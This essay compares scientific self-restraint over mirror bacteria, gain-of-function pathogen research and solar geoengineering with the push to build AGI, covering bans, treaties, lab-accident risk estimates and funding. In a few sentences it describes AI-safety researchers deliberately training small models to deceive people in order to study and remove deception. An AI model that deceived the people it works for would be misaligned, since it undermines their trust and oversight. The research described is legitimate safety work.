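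Open Philanthropy, the main donor to AI safety, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, and someone on its biosecurity staff suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study this and other dangers. By February 2022 Esvelt was alarmed enough to explain his reasoning over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he then consulted. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group, including Szostak and the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, tried to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Glass, who joined after Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy visited him, told Ornes, "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill."

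Adamala, who works at the University of Minnesota, had received some of the National Science Foundation's money. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass say they started working on a mirror cell in about 2018 and looked forward to its success. Both have given up the work, and so has Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah who once hoped to help create mirror life, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

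These scientists had wanted to build mirror bacteria and turned against the idea anyway, which is evidence against the view that scientists renounce only what they dislike. Open Philanthropy's record fits Cremer and Kemp's complaint better. It gave OpenAI a grant in 2017, two years before it started funding the research that helped turn biologists against mirror life. But other well-funded groups were already trying to build AGI in 2017, so refusing OpenAI's request would not have ended the attempt, whereas persuading a few dozen people came close to ending the attempt to build mirror cells.

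### From a paper to official advice

Adamala and colleagues called for a ban on projects meant to produce mirror bacteria, and asked funders not to fund them, unless strong evidence appears that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted this ban rather than a pause while safety rules were written, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build mirror bacteria. They also recommended steps to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and asked governments to consider monitoring sales of some materials.

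The scientists wanted no new limits on most other research with mirror molecules. The body breaks these molecules down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them, so they could serve as long-lasting drugs. The scientists also thought most work on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness should continue.

Funders and international bodies have largely accepted the main recommendation. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies have announced they won't fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, Ornes reports. The British public funder UKRI has issued guidance, and scientists signed a statement on the subject at the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar conference, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In February 2026 the World Health Organization found few foreseeable benefits in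 mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. A month later the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called for international guardrails "well before mirror life becomes possible".

There have also been many meetings. Several of the paper's authors founded a charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. At its request, the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, held a two-day workshop in September 2025. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) discusses another workshop, on biosafety and biosecurity, with more than 125 participants.

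These measures consist of strong advice and some funders' refusal to pay for the work. A foundation can withhold its own money and UNESCO can recommend a moratorium, but neither can inspect a laboratory. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) used a mirror microbe as one of its hypothetical cases. It concluded that such cases raise problems of detection, control and international coordination that existing governance frameworks "are not yet designed to address".

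### Studying the danger without the organism

Much of the argument about immunity concerns how bodies respond to particular molecules, which researchers can test separately by exposing immune cells or animals to a mirror protein. A mirror protein can't reproduce, so an accident with one stays small. Researchers can also develop ways to detect mirror organisms, and can survey the microbes and phages in soil and seawater so that they would notice a change. Adamala and colleagues say that none of this requires a mirror bacterium or its key precursors, and that work on countermeasures should be open and international so that other countries trust it. Some research on enhanced pathogens is different because the experiment itself creates the hazard.

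Experiments on parts might show that human immune cells overlook a mirror protein, but they can't show whether a whole mirror cell would thrive in a wheat field. Speakers at the 2025 workshop, whose discussions appear in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), disagreed about how dangerous mirror cells would be in nature. Their open questions included whether such cells would survive there and what might eat them. Kay has said there isn't enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, IFLScience reported.

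When a technology's benefits are small, a decision not to build it can be justified even if the risk is that uncertain. If there is one chance in a thousand that making mirror bacteria would eventually kill a billion people, the expected loss is a million lives. To justify that risk, the bacteria would have to save more than a million people whom chemists couldn't save by making mirror drugs directly, and no one has suggested a use remotely like that. Even if the risk were a hundred times smaller, they would still have to save more than 10,000. The same calculation can give a different result for AGI because its builders expect enormous benefits, so it matters a great deal whether the risk is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

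AI-safety researchers also study parts and weaker versions, for instance by testing whether today's models deceive users. But companies sell today's models and build on them to make the next ones. A mirror protein in a test tube is much further from a mirror bacterium than today's models are from AGI.

### Doubts about the risk and the limits

Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life is at "about position 382 on my list" of threats to the human race, though he wants more study because so much is unknown. He said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" because most of the world's food has the wrong handedness for them. Other critics note that sugar chains called glycans already occur in both mirror-image forms, including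 on pathogens, and that immune systems can recognise both.

These are good reasons to doubt the worst case. A bacterium that grows slowly in soil might never spread across a continent, but it could still be deadly in a hospital. The *Science* paper argues that even a mirror bacterium confined to a few hosts and ecosystems could do unprecedented harm. Although the glycans show that reversed handedness alone doesn't hide a molecule from the immune system, an immune system still might not cope with a cell in which nearly everything is reversed.

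Some sceptics object mainly that mirror life is far away. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that it lies "far beyond the reach of present-day science". In Cara (2026), *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, the materials scientist Richard Robinson makes a similar point and adds that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable or stable outside controlled conditions. Another expert Cara asked did not take the threat seriously at all, because no one has come close to making mirror life. But how far away mirror life is doesn't affect how dangerous it would be once made. The distance also means that an early ban would shut down very little existing work.

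Mirror bacteria may also be getting easier to build. In July 2026 Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that Adamala's team had made synthetic cells, of ordinary handedness, that feed, grow and reproduce. Her own paper had warned that progress on ordinary synthetic cells could one day help someone make mirror ones. She may therefore have brought mirror bacteria closer while campaigning against them, which would be the biological counterpart of capability spillover. The defence is that ordinary synthetic cells are valuable in themselves and that much of the research doesn't directly help anyone make a mirror bacterium. AI-safety researchers at AI companies defend their work in much the same way.

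The hardest dispute is over where to stop, and it centres on the ribosome, the machine in every cell that makes proteins. Adamala and others would forbid mirror ribosomes because they think the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu replies that mirror ribosomes might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can, and that they are still far from a living thing. He has called a broad moratorium on early research premature, and would prefer guidelines that cover the risks of all unnatural molecules, mirrored or not.

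Opinions on the mirror ribosome don't depend only on opinions about the danger. At the 2025 workshop, Ellington said that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, despite his doubts. Another participant, Joel Schneider, thought significant technical hurdles might remain even after one was built. Smith wanted unambiguous milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence, while Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to decide on measures to reduce the risk. At a 2026 panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of broad global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

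Drawing the line at the mirror ribosome might delay or prevent some of the drugs Zhu has in mind. Drawing it at the complete organism would sacrifice almost nothing, but it would leave less time to react if somebody came close to building one. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts a line at the complete organism, but that doesn't mean they agree about the ribosome.

### Why stopping was cheap

Few people had to stop, and hardly anyone was left to persuade once the leading enthusiasts had changed their minds. Adamala and Glass write that "very few laboratories" are interested in creating mirror life, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no group known to be working on it.

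Little money was at stake either. The two American grants totaled less than 1% of the lowest estimate of a mirror cell's cost. No company had promised one to its shareholders, and no customers were waiting. A mirror cell was so far off that nobody had to abandon a nearly finished product. The scientists who gave up the goal kept their careers, and Adamala still makes non-mirror cells.

Most importantly, people could have most of the benefits without building mirror bacteria. The bacteria might have been used to produce mirror drugs, but chemists can already make many such molecules without a living cell. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to develop new medicines and materials with specialised systems instead of AGI, and people disagree about how well that would work.

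Some of these advantages could disappear. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report warned that ordinary, well-meant scientific progress would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns. Glass told the magazine that he can imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life safely: "trust us, we'll keep this bio-contained". Such a company would have investors and a launch date, so persuading it to stop would be much more like persuading an AI company.

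### Asilomar, where the pause was temporary

The best-known case of biologists restraining themselves ended differently, with the research resuming under safety rules. In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an engineered microbe might escape and infect people. In 1975 geneticists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to work out rules, and agreed to hold back until safety guidelines were in place. The US National Institutes of Health issued those guidelines in June 1976, sorting experiments by risk and matching them to levels of laboratory containment.

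Asilomar addressed how to do recombinant DNA research safely. That made sense because the field covered thousands of possible experiments, most of them much less dangerous than the worst, and laboratories could match containment to the risk, from an open bench to a room behind airlocks. This approach doesn't transfer well to mirror bacteria if Adamala and colleagues are right that a single escape could be irreversible and that others would learn from even a well-contained strain how to make an uncontained one. They recommend against creating mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards.

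Asilomar was less orderly than people tend to remember. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that it was "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and technical questions crowded out discussion of the people the technology would affect. By his account, the scientists got down to writing guidelines only after the lawyers brought up liability.

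## Dangerous pathogen research: when studying a hazard means making it

Researchers can study the dangers of mirror bacteria without making one, but biologists who study ordinary diseases often need the pathogen itself. To test whether a vaccine works against a new strain of anthrax, they need the strain, and if the country that has it won't share it, they may have to make it. Some safety researchers in fields other than AI therefore do create the hazards they study, and scientists and governments have argued for decades about when they should.

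### A treaty that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office. In Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also promise never to develop or obtain weapons or equipment designed to use such germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

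*The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the treaty's ban on germs isn't absolute. A vaccine laboratory may keep a flask of anthrax but an arsenal may not, and a flask is easier to justify than a tonne. Some legal scholars read the treaty's ban on weapons, however, as having no exception for defence. They reason, according to Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment*, that if countries could keep munitions for research, a country that was cheating could collect every component of a biological weapon and call it defence.

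It is hard for outsiders to judge the purpose of pathogen research. A laboratory that makes a vaccine-resistant germ to improve the vaccine has the same germ, and much the same skills, as one that plans to attack vaccinated soldiers. The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for routine inspections that might help distinguish them. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then employed tens of thousands of people to turn anthrax, smallpox and plague into weapons, while insisting that the work was defensive.

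In 2004, Tucker called the result a "biological security dilemma". Because governments can't see each other's intentions, they respond to each other's capabilities. One country's defensive research may lead a rival to start its own, and either programme could gradually become a weapons programme.

### A germ bomb without a fuse

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969. The order implementing his decision still allowed research into offensive methods when defence required it, but didn't specify which research qualified. The *New York Times* article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 4 September 2001) revealed how far officials had taken this permission.

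They described three secret projects. In the first, Clear Vision, the CIA wanted to know how well a small Soviet bomb would spread germs. Its spies tried to find or buy one and failed, so the agency built a copy. In the second, the Pentagon assembled a germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts that anyone could buy. Both teams used harmless substitutes for germs, and the bomb had no fuse. The third project was still a plan. Russian scientists had reported a modified anthrax strain that defeated Russia's vaccine in hamsters, and had promised a sample that never came. The Pentagon proposed to make the strain and test it against the American vaccine, which it was giving to its soldiers.

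Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that the bomb was legal because its purpose was defensive. But a State Department official argued that the treaty barred even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the purpose, and another official agreed.

The State Department official seems to have had the better argument. According to the Red Cross overview, the United States objected when another country once reserved the right to decide which equipment the treaty covered. It held that the ban covers items whose design shows that they could have only the forbidden use, or that someone intended them to be capable of it. A copy of a Soviet germ bomb fits that description fairly well, even without a fuse. The bomb itself, though, was nearly harmless. The anthrax would have been far more dangerous, but it was easier to justify under the treaty, which allows germs for protective purposes,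 because the test would have shown whether the soldiers' vaccine worked.

Secrecy made all three projects look worse. The United States had left them out of the annual declarations that treaty members make to reassure each other. Tucker thought the US government would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation for the same work. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* cites a European official who said other countries would now find it easier to pass off their own projects as defence. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, judged the research "foolish, but not illegal" and wanted scientists to do such experiments in the open.

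Tucker also doubted that making new germs was useful, because defenders have to guess what an enemy would make and tend to assume the enemy thinks as they do. A disloyal employee can also carry a culture out of the building in a small plastic vial. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* concludes that some of these projects made attacks more likely by weakening the international norm against deliberately causing disease.

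### The bird flu experiments

The term "gain-of-function" has caused a lot of confusion because biologists use it both for any change that gives an organism a new property and for experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, shouted at each other in a Senate hearing about whether the government had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that required a special review.

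The controversy began ten years earlier with H5N1, a bird flu that rarely spread from person to person but had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Fouchier called his "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

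*COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that both teams were looking for genetic markers of a virus that could spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. If those markers turned up in farm birds, officials might act before anyone caught the virus. Supporters also hoped for earlier and better vaccines. Kawaoka pointed out that the virus needed few mutations to spread among mammals and that some were already circulating in wild strains, "so that risk already exists in nature", according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*.

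The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied in *Scientific American* in 2015 that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes, in ways that scientists barely understand. A list of worrying mutations from one strain might therefore mislead people monitoring another. He added that no such method had ever identified a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic. This is a serious objection to the surveillance argument, although a lack of past successes doesn't prove that better methods would fail. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) applied the Nuremberg Code of research ethics, which allows researchers to risk human life only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method could achieve them. They argued that safer methods would do more for both vaccines and surveillance.

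In December 2011 the US government, on its biosecurity advisers' recommendation, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that might help someone copy the viruses. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. Two months later the advisers changed their minds and voted to recommend full publication, unanimously for a revised version of one paper and by 12 to 6 for the other.

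The pause lasted a year, and the people who called it decided when to end it. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued that researchers whose governments approved should resume work that was "essential for pandemic preparedness". Governments disagreed about what was safe. Dutch advisers accepted a reinforced version of the second-highest level of laboratory containment, while Canada's public health agency required the highest.

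Cremer and Kemp were right that scholars of existential risk have often favoured halting this kind of work, but many of the virologists doing it never intended more than a short break. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) recount in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that, after the pause, 22 virologists announced that they wanted to do similar experiments with another bird flu, H7N9.

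### When may a scientist make a new pathogen?

In February 2013 the US health department issued rules for funding H5N1 experiments of this kind. Under the most important rule, scientists could make a virus only if it could also evolve naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle, because it forbids pathogens that somebody has simply dreamed up. If a virus would never arise in nature, a defence against it is worth very little, and the only likely source of a pandemic is the laboratory that made it.

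The next year, America's leading government laboratories had a series of accidents. Staff shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be dead, found vials of smallpox that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but in October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Agencies could make exceptions for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

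Scientists had split into two camps by then. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail such experiments until somebody had measured the risks and benefits objectively. Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that laboratories could do the research safely and that nobody could calculate its benefits accurately, because research results are often unexpected. They may be right about the benefits, but this weakens their case, because a promise of better vaccines can't justify much risk if the benefits are so hard to predict.

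### One pandemic in 33 billion years

The published estimates of the risk differ by factors of millions. Lipsitch and his colleague Tom Inglesby started from records of infections in laboratories at the second-highest containment level. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports that they estimated each year of such research in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. On those figures, ten laboratories doing this work for ten years would have a roughly 1 to 10 per cent chance of starting a pandemic.

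Multiplying the probabilities by the death tolls gives an average of 200 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (The published range starts at 2,000, apparently because it pairs the lowest death toll with the higher probability.) A laboratory could plausibly save 200 lives a year by improving a flu vaccine, but it could hardly save 1.4 million.

Fouchier used the same infection data but also accounted for the special precautions in his own laboratory. He concluded that his work would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one every 1,000 to 10,000 years for each laboratory, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

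Fouchier had a point, since a laboratory with extra safeguards should do better than an average drawn from laboratories with ordinary ones. But nobody can know a risk as precisely as one in 33 billion, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation is much larger than that. As the accidents of 2014 illustrate, masks, airlocks and filtered air do little good if a worker mistakes live anthrax for dead and sends it to someone else.

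The accident record gives some support to both sides. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases of dangerous germs and toxins, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved an infected worker, but none of the workers died or infected anyone else. However, many of the germs on the official danger list, such as anthrax, barely spread between people. A flu virus altered to spread through the air would leave a laboratory much less room for error.

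A study for the US government by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific gave an estimate between the extremes. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, it put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave a similar range for just one laboratory. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's figure to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to include other countries, assuming that a quarter of the research is American. The result is a worldwide chance of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. The highest estimate would mean one pandemic every 125 years, which is too often to ignore. If the lowest is right, there would be one about every 6,000 years, and the research might be worth doing even if it only slightly improved the world's defences against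 natural flu.

### From four reviews to a ban

The White House published guidance in January 2017 for ending the funding pause, and the health department put it into effect that December. Reviewers would consider whether a project's benefits justified its risks and whether there was a safer way to answer the same question. The guidance also changed the No Blue Sky principle, which had required that the new pathogen be one that nature could produce. The pathogen now had to be a "credible source of a potential future human pandemic", which could include pathogens that other people might make.

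Over the next seven years the health department reviewed only four projects under these rules. It approved two after changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of the third, and rejected the fourth. But in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pathogens of this kind. Epstein writes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research escaped review, and he finds neither explanation very reassuring.

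The government wrote a broader policy in May 2024, and Epstein's main criticism is that it dropped the No Blue Sky principle. Agencies never put the policy into practice. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an executive order to replace it the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House 120 days to write new rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for such work within days, according to its *Implementation Update*. The White House missed the 120-day deadline, Reason (2025) reported, and finished the rules more than ten months late.

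The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, says federal agencies may no longer fund research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more contagious, helping it resist drugs or immunity, letting it infect new hosts, and reviving an extinct one. The government would almost certainly refuse to fund the 2011 ferret experiments today. The ban also covers mirror organisms. An independent body must first review any project that might fall under the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

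The ban is not absolute. A footnote directs officials to weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm, so two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for years, said the policy might prove either too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it would scare people away from infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects the government had paused since 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

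The paused projects were still waiting in mid-November 2026. At that time *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed NIH's detailed guidance as something to watch for. A company that takes no federal money can continue, because only Congress could extend the ban to it. The policy also doesn't forbid researchers to design a dangerous pathogen on a computer, unless they work with certain foreign countries or institutions, but the rules apply once somebody proposes to make it.

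### A sample or a product

A virologist who makes a more contagious flu virus intends to keep a few vials of it in a locked freezer. Nobody plans to sell it, and the project would be a disaster if the virus ever infected the public. AI builders, by contrast, intend AGI to be used all over the world. Pathogen research therefore gives them a precedent for making a dangerous system in a closed laboratory to learn how it behaves, but not for releasing one.

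AGI developers' best answer is that they don't want to release what they fear either. They fear an AGI with the wrong aims and hope to sell one with the right aims, whereas no version of pandemic flu would be useful to release. This is a fair reply if developers can tell the two kinds of AGI apart before release. Virologists never have to make that judgment because they keep every version of the virus in storage.

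Keeping a virus in a freezer doesn't fully contain the risk. The virus can escape even if its maker never meant to release it, and an AI system might also do damage before its developer releases it. Scientists also publish what they learn, which is why the American advisers worried about the ferret papers even though the viruses were locked away. Publishing a way to make AI systems more capable creates a similar problem. Some AI-safety work closely resembles the ferret experiments. Researchers deliberately train a small model to deceive people so that they can study how deception arises and how to remove it. They don't want deceptive models in the world, and the models they use are generally too weak to do much harm.

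AGI would fail the original No Blue Sky test because nature won't produce it. It might pass the looser 2017 version, but only if somebody else would otherwise build it. The Pentagon had firmer grounds for its anthrax plan, since Russian scientists had already reported making the strain. No rival has AGI, so nobody needs to reproduce a rival's system to test defences against it. A company that builds AGI because others might is acting on a forecast. Those others can see its progress but not its intentions, so they may speed up in response.

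## Solar geoengineering: research on something many hope never to use

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth, mainly by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the best-known version, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spread tiny reflective particles in the stratosphere, above most of the weather. Other versions would brighten low clouds over the sea or thin the high clouds that trap heat. Many of the scientists who study solar geoengineering hope that governments never have to use it, but governments might one day use it on the whole planet, whereas a virologist who makes a dangerous flu virus never wants it to reach the public.

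Volcanic eruptions have shown that particles in the stratosphere can cool the planet. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo threw about ten million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface was about half a degree Celsius cooler over the following year. Particles stay there for a year or two, whereas sulphur pollution near the ground washes out in about a week, so relatively little sulphur is needed. Crutzen (2006), in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*, estimated the cost at $25 billion per million tonnes of sulphur. On his figures, offsetting the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would take 2.7 to 5.3 million tonnes a year, at an annual cost of about $66 billion to $133 billion.

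The cooling wouldn't undo climate change. Carbon dioxide would keep making the oceans more acidic, and the particles might damage the ozone layer or disturb the Indian monsoon, according to the National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021). Crutzen thought people could stop quickly if something went wrong, since the particles would be gone within a few years. But the National Academies warned that, because the particles disappear so soon, stopping the flights after they had masked a lot of warming would make that warming arrive catastrophically fast. Whoever started might have to continue for a very long time.

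Many researchers would prefer that solar geoengineering never be used, because cutting emissions would avoid its risks. They study it because a hotter planet may be worse. The Salata Institute (2024), Harvard's climate institute, describes this as a choice between risks. It says a geoengineered climate would have some new features but might well be safer than a warmer climate without geoengineering.

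### From a taboo to a start-up

Crutzen had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, so people noticed when he took up the idea. He began his essay by noting that particle pollution was killing more than 500,000 people a year but also shading the planet, so cleaning the air would make the world warmer. He wrote that research on this kind of climate engineering "should not be tabooed", and wanted it to start with computer models and move on to small tests in the atmosphere if the models looked promising. He added that it would be best if emissions fell so far that nobody needed the scheme, but that "currently, this looks like a pious wish".

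Four years later another researcher asked Crutzen whether people would ever have to use solar geoengineering. "I'm afraid, yes," he replied, according to SRM360's *Different Takes*. His attitude resembles that of people in AI safety who wish nobody could build AGI but think somebody will, though Crutzen responded by calling for research rather than by starting a company to deploy the technology.

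In the same collection, the climate scientist Ben Kravitz recalls that when he started in 2007, he could read every paper on geoengineering in a couple of days. Publications then multiplied. The political scientist Ina Möller thinks Crutzen gets too much of the credit, because American officials and scientists had discussed such schemes since 1965 and interest was already growing again by 2003.

In 2021 the National Academies recommended that the United States spend $100 million to $200 million on research over five years. They also recommended a code of conduct, a public registry of projects and "exit ramps", which Grist's *It's time for the U.S. to research solar geoengineering* describes as criteria and procedures for ending a research programme. They said scientists should experiment outdoors only if they couldn't get the answer from laboratories, models or volcanoes, and that each experiment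 should release much less material than accepted sources such as fireworks or airliners. Lowry (2021) wrote in *New Report Says U.S. Should Cautiously Pursue Solar Geoengineering Research* that the research "should not be designed to advance future deployment". The committee's chair, Chris Field, said the research might show that solar geoengineering wasn't worth considering further.

By then Harvard was already having trouble with its own experiment, a planned balloon flight to study how particles behave in the stratosphere. The researchers called off a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous people and environmentalists objected. Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (April 2024) reported that the university had suspended the whole project. It also quoted a speaker who said that the number of scientific field experiments on aerosol injection in the stratosphere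 "stands at zero".

### The call for a non-use agreement

In January 2022, more than 60 senior climate scientists and governance scholars launched a campaign for an international agreement never to use solar geoengineering (Hulme, *International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*). *Solar geoengineering* (Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, 2022) makes the case for the agreement. Governments that joined would stop their funding agencies from supporting development of the technology, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents, and promise not to deploy anything that others developed. They would also oppose treating solar geoengineering as a policy option in international bodies, including in the assessments of the UN's climate panel.

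Biermann and colleagues mainly worry about who would control solar geoengineering. Somebody would have to decide how much to cool the planet, for how long and from which latitudes, and each choice would affect countries differently. They think the poorest countries would need a collective veto, which the powerful ones would never grant. No existing body could enforce a decision, since the UN General Assembly has no enforcement powers and the Security Council can't act against its five permanent members.

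They also point out that governments have banned dangerous technologies before, including biological weapons, without stifling legitimate science. Their proposed agreement would still allow ordinary climate research. But they want it to discourage work on geoengineering well beyond outdoor tests, and say that promises not to use the technology would by themselves reduce the incentives to research it. They go further than the mirror-life scientists, who oppose creating the organism but encourage research on countermeasures.

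Neither proposal has prevailed. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £57 million on 26 projects between 2026 and 2029, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). Five of the projects include outdoor experiments. In one, described in SRM360's *ARIA-funded Outdoor Experiments*, researchers will pump seawater onto a patch of Arctic ice to see whether the ice thickens. Each experiment needs an independent environmental assessment, consultation with local people and approval from an oversight committee. ARIA says it opposes deploying any of these methods and won't fund deployment.

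The American-Israeli company Stardust, by contrast, aims to deploy the technology. *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, a newsletter's review of the year, reports that Stardust raised $60 million that year, planned airborne experiments for April 2026, hoped for deployment by the end of the decade and had been quietly lobbying Congress. In September 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reported that the company wanted governments as customers.

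### Does research weaken the effort to cut emissions?

Critics say this research makes solar geoengineering more likely to be used, even if every scientist involved would prefer emission cuts. One worry is moral hazard, where protection against a risk makes people take more of it. If voters hear that aircraft could cool the planet, they may care less about reducing coal use.

Researchers have tested whether learning about solar geoengineering makes ordinary people less willing to support climate action, and mostly haven't found that it does. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) told some members of a representative sample of 2,284 Americans about solar geoengineering. Everyone could then donate real money they had earned in the study to climate charities, and click on links to climate petitions. The researchers also asked about support for a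 carbon tax and plans to reduce emissions, using a scoring system that rewards honest answers. The information made no significant difference. Because a study can miss an effect by being too small, they also ran equivalence tests, which suggested that the data could rule out an effect large enough to matter.

*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* reports a much larger experiment on Facebook, which reached about 340,000 people with messages about either solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Compared with ordinary climate messages, these did little to put people off the environmental charity involved or to frighten them into supporting it, except when the messengers or the wording were extreme.

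Individuals don't negotiate climate treaties, so Cherry used a game in which groups decided together how much to cut emissions. Some groups had the option of geoengineering. Cherry found no evidence of moral hazard, and if anything, the groups with that option cut emissions more.

These results make it unlikely that a balanced news story about reflective particles will turn many people against climate policy. Biermann and colleagues fear that energy companies and oil-dependent countries will use the prospect of geoengineering to delay emission cuts. The results tell us little about that risk, and researchers can't run a randomized experiment on governments. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* mentions a handful of game-theory studies in which the prospect of geoengineering might help countries reach a climate agreement, though possibly with smaller emission cuts.

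SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) found no evidence that fossil-fuel interests were funding the field. This is mildly reassuring, although some funders don't disclose everything, and an oil company can quote research that others paid for. Carbon dioxide emissions are now more than 25 per cent higher than when Crutzen wrote his essay, but it would be hard to blame him, because countries were already failing to cut emissions and that failure was his reason for writing it. The temptation to delay cuts would probably be greater once a fleet of aircraft was ready to fly.

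### People with a stake, and an idea that sounds normal

Research also creates jobs, reputations and companies that depend on the subject. The National Academies acknowledged that their own programme might "create a community invested in moving toward deployment". SRM360 counts $214 million of funding between 2021 and 2025, 11 times the total for 2011 to 2015. About a fifth of all funding so far has gone to non-profits that raise awareness or campaign. AI safety's main donor, Coefficient Giving, has given or promised $16.7 million.

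That five-year total is slightly more than the National Academies recommended for the United States alone, but most of it came from elsewhere. The American government has spent or promised only $26.5 million in all. Stardust's $75 million makes up 35 per cent of the five-year total, and the exit ramps designed for public programmes do not apply to that money.

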